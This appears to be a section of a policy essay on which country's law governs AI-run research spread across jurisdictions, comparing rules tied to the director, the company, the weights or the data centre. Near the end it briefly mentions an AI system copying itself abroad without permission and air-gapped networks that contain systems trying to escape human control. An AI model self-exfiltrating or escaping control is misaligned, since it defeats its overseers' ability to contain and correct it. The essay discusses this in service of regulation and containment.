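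### Where automated research legally takes place

Suppose a research director in London instructs AI systems whose weights are in Abu Dhabi and whose experiments run in a data centre in Malaysia. Which country's law applies to the research?

Earlier cases offer only partial guidance. Copyright law looks at where the copying happens, which by analogy would place the research in Abu Dhabi and Malaysia, where the computers do the work. The FDA claimed authority over John Zhang's fertility treatment because he had modified the eggs in New York, even though the pregnancy began in Mexico. On that approach, Britain could also claim authority, because the director gave the instructions there. But a British law against "conducting" automated research might not cover a director who typed one sentence and went home for the week. Legislators would have to specify what the restriction attached to:

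| What the restriction attaches to | Whom or what it would cover | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The director's location | Anyone who directs the research from inside the country | Send the director abroad |
| The company, wherever it works | Its staff, subsidiaries and rented chips in all three countries | Give up its home headquarters and owners, or leave the work to an independent foreign company |
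| The weights | Any use of a particular model, as far as the country's law reaches | Use a different model |
| The data centre | Research on chips inside the country | Rent chips abroad, or disguise the work |

The director's location is the weakest of these, because it matters less as people give AI systems fewer instructions, and one person can easily move abroad. A rule about where a company stores its weights would also achieve little, because copies can be stored in many countries at once and have no effect until someone runs them.

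Restricting a particular model has a different problem, which is that other models can use the computing capacity this frees. In August, OpenAI moved its most capable model, Astra, to more secure research environments because of concern about the model's cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to certain training work on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so the total hardly changed. The move may still have reduced the risk, because the other models were presumably less dangerous. A law meant to slow automated research as a whole would have to cover those models too.

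Data centres are the easiest part of AI-run research to find, and a government can inspect those on its own territory. Their operators would still have to distinguish automated research from other work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that software could label each job submitted to a group of chips, but developers have not yet built such software. The labels would also reveal commercially sensitive information.

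A restriction should therefore apply mainly to the company and cover everything it does or pays for, as consolidated supervision does for banks. Data-centre records would help officials check the company's claims. This approach would work best while only a few companies have the chips and models to do the research. It would do little about a foreign company with no ties to the restricting country, or about an AI system that copied itself abroad without permission.

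Such a law would also need to limit the total compute a company uses for automated research. A threshold for each training run, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would not cover small experiments, however many the company ran.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to run certain automated research systems on networks with no outside connection, mainly to prevent theft of the weights and to contain systems that try to escape human control. This could also simplify the legal question, because the weights and the experiments would have to be in the same place, and the director would have to go there to give instructions.
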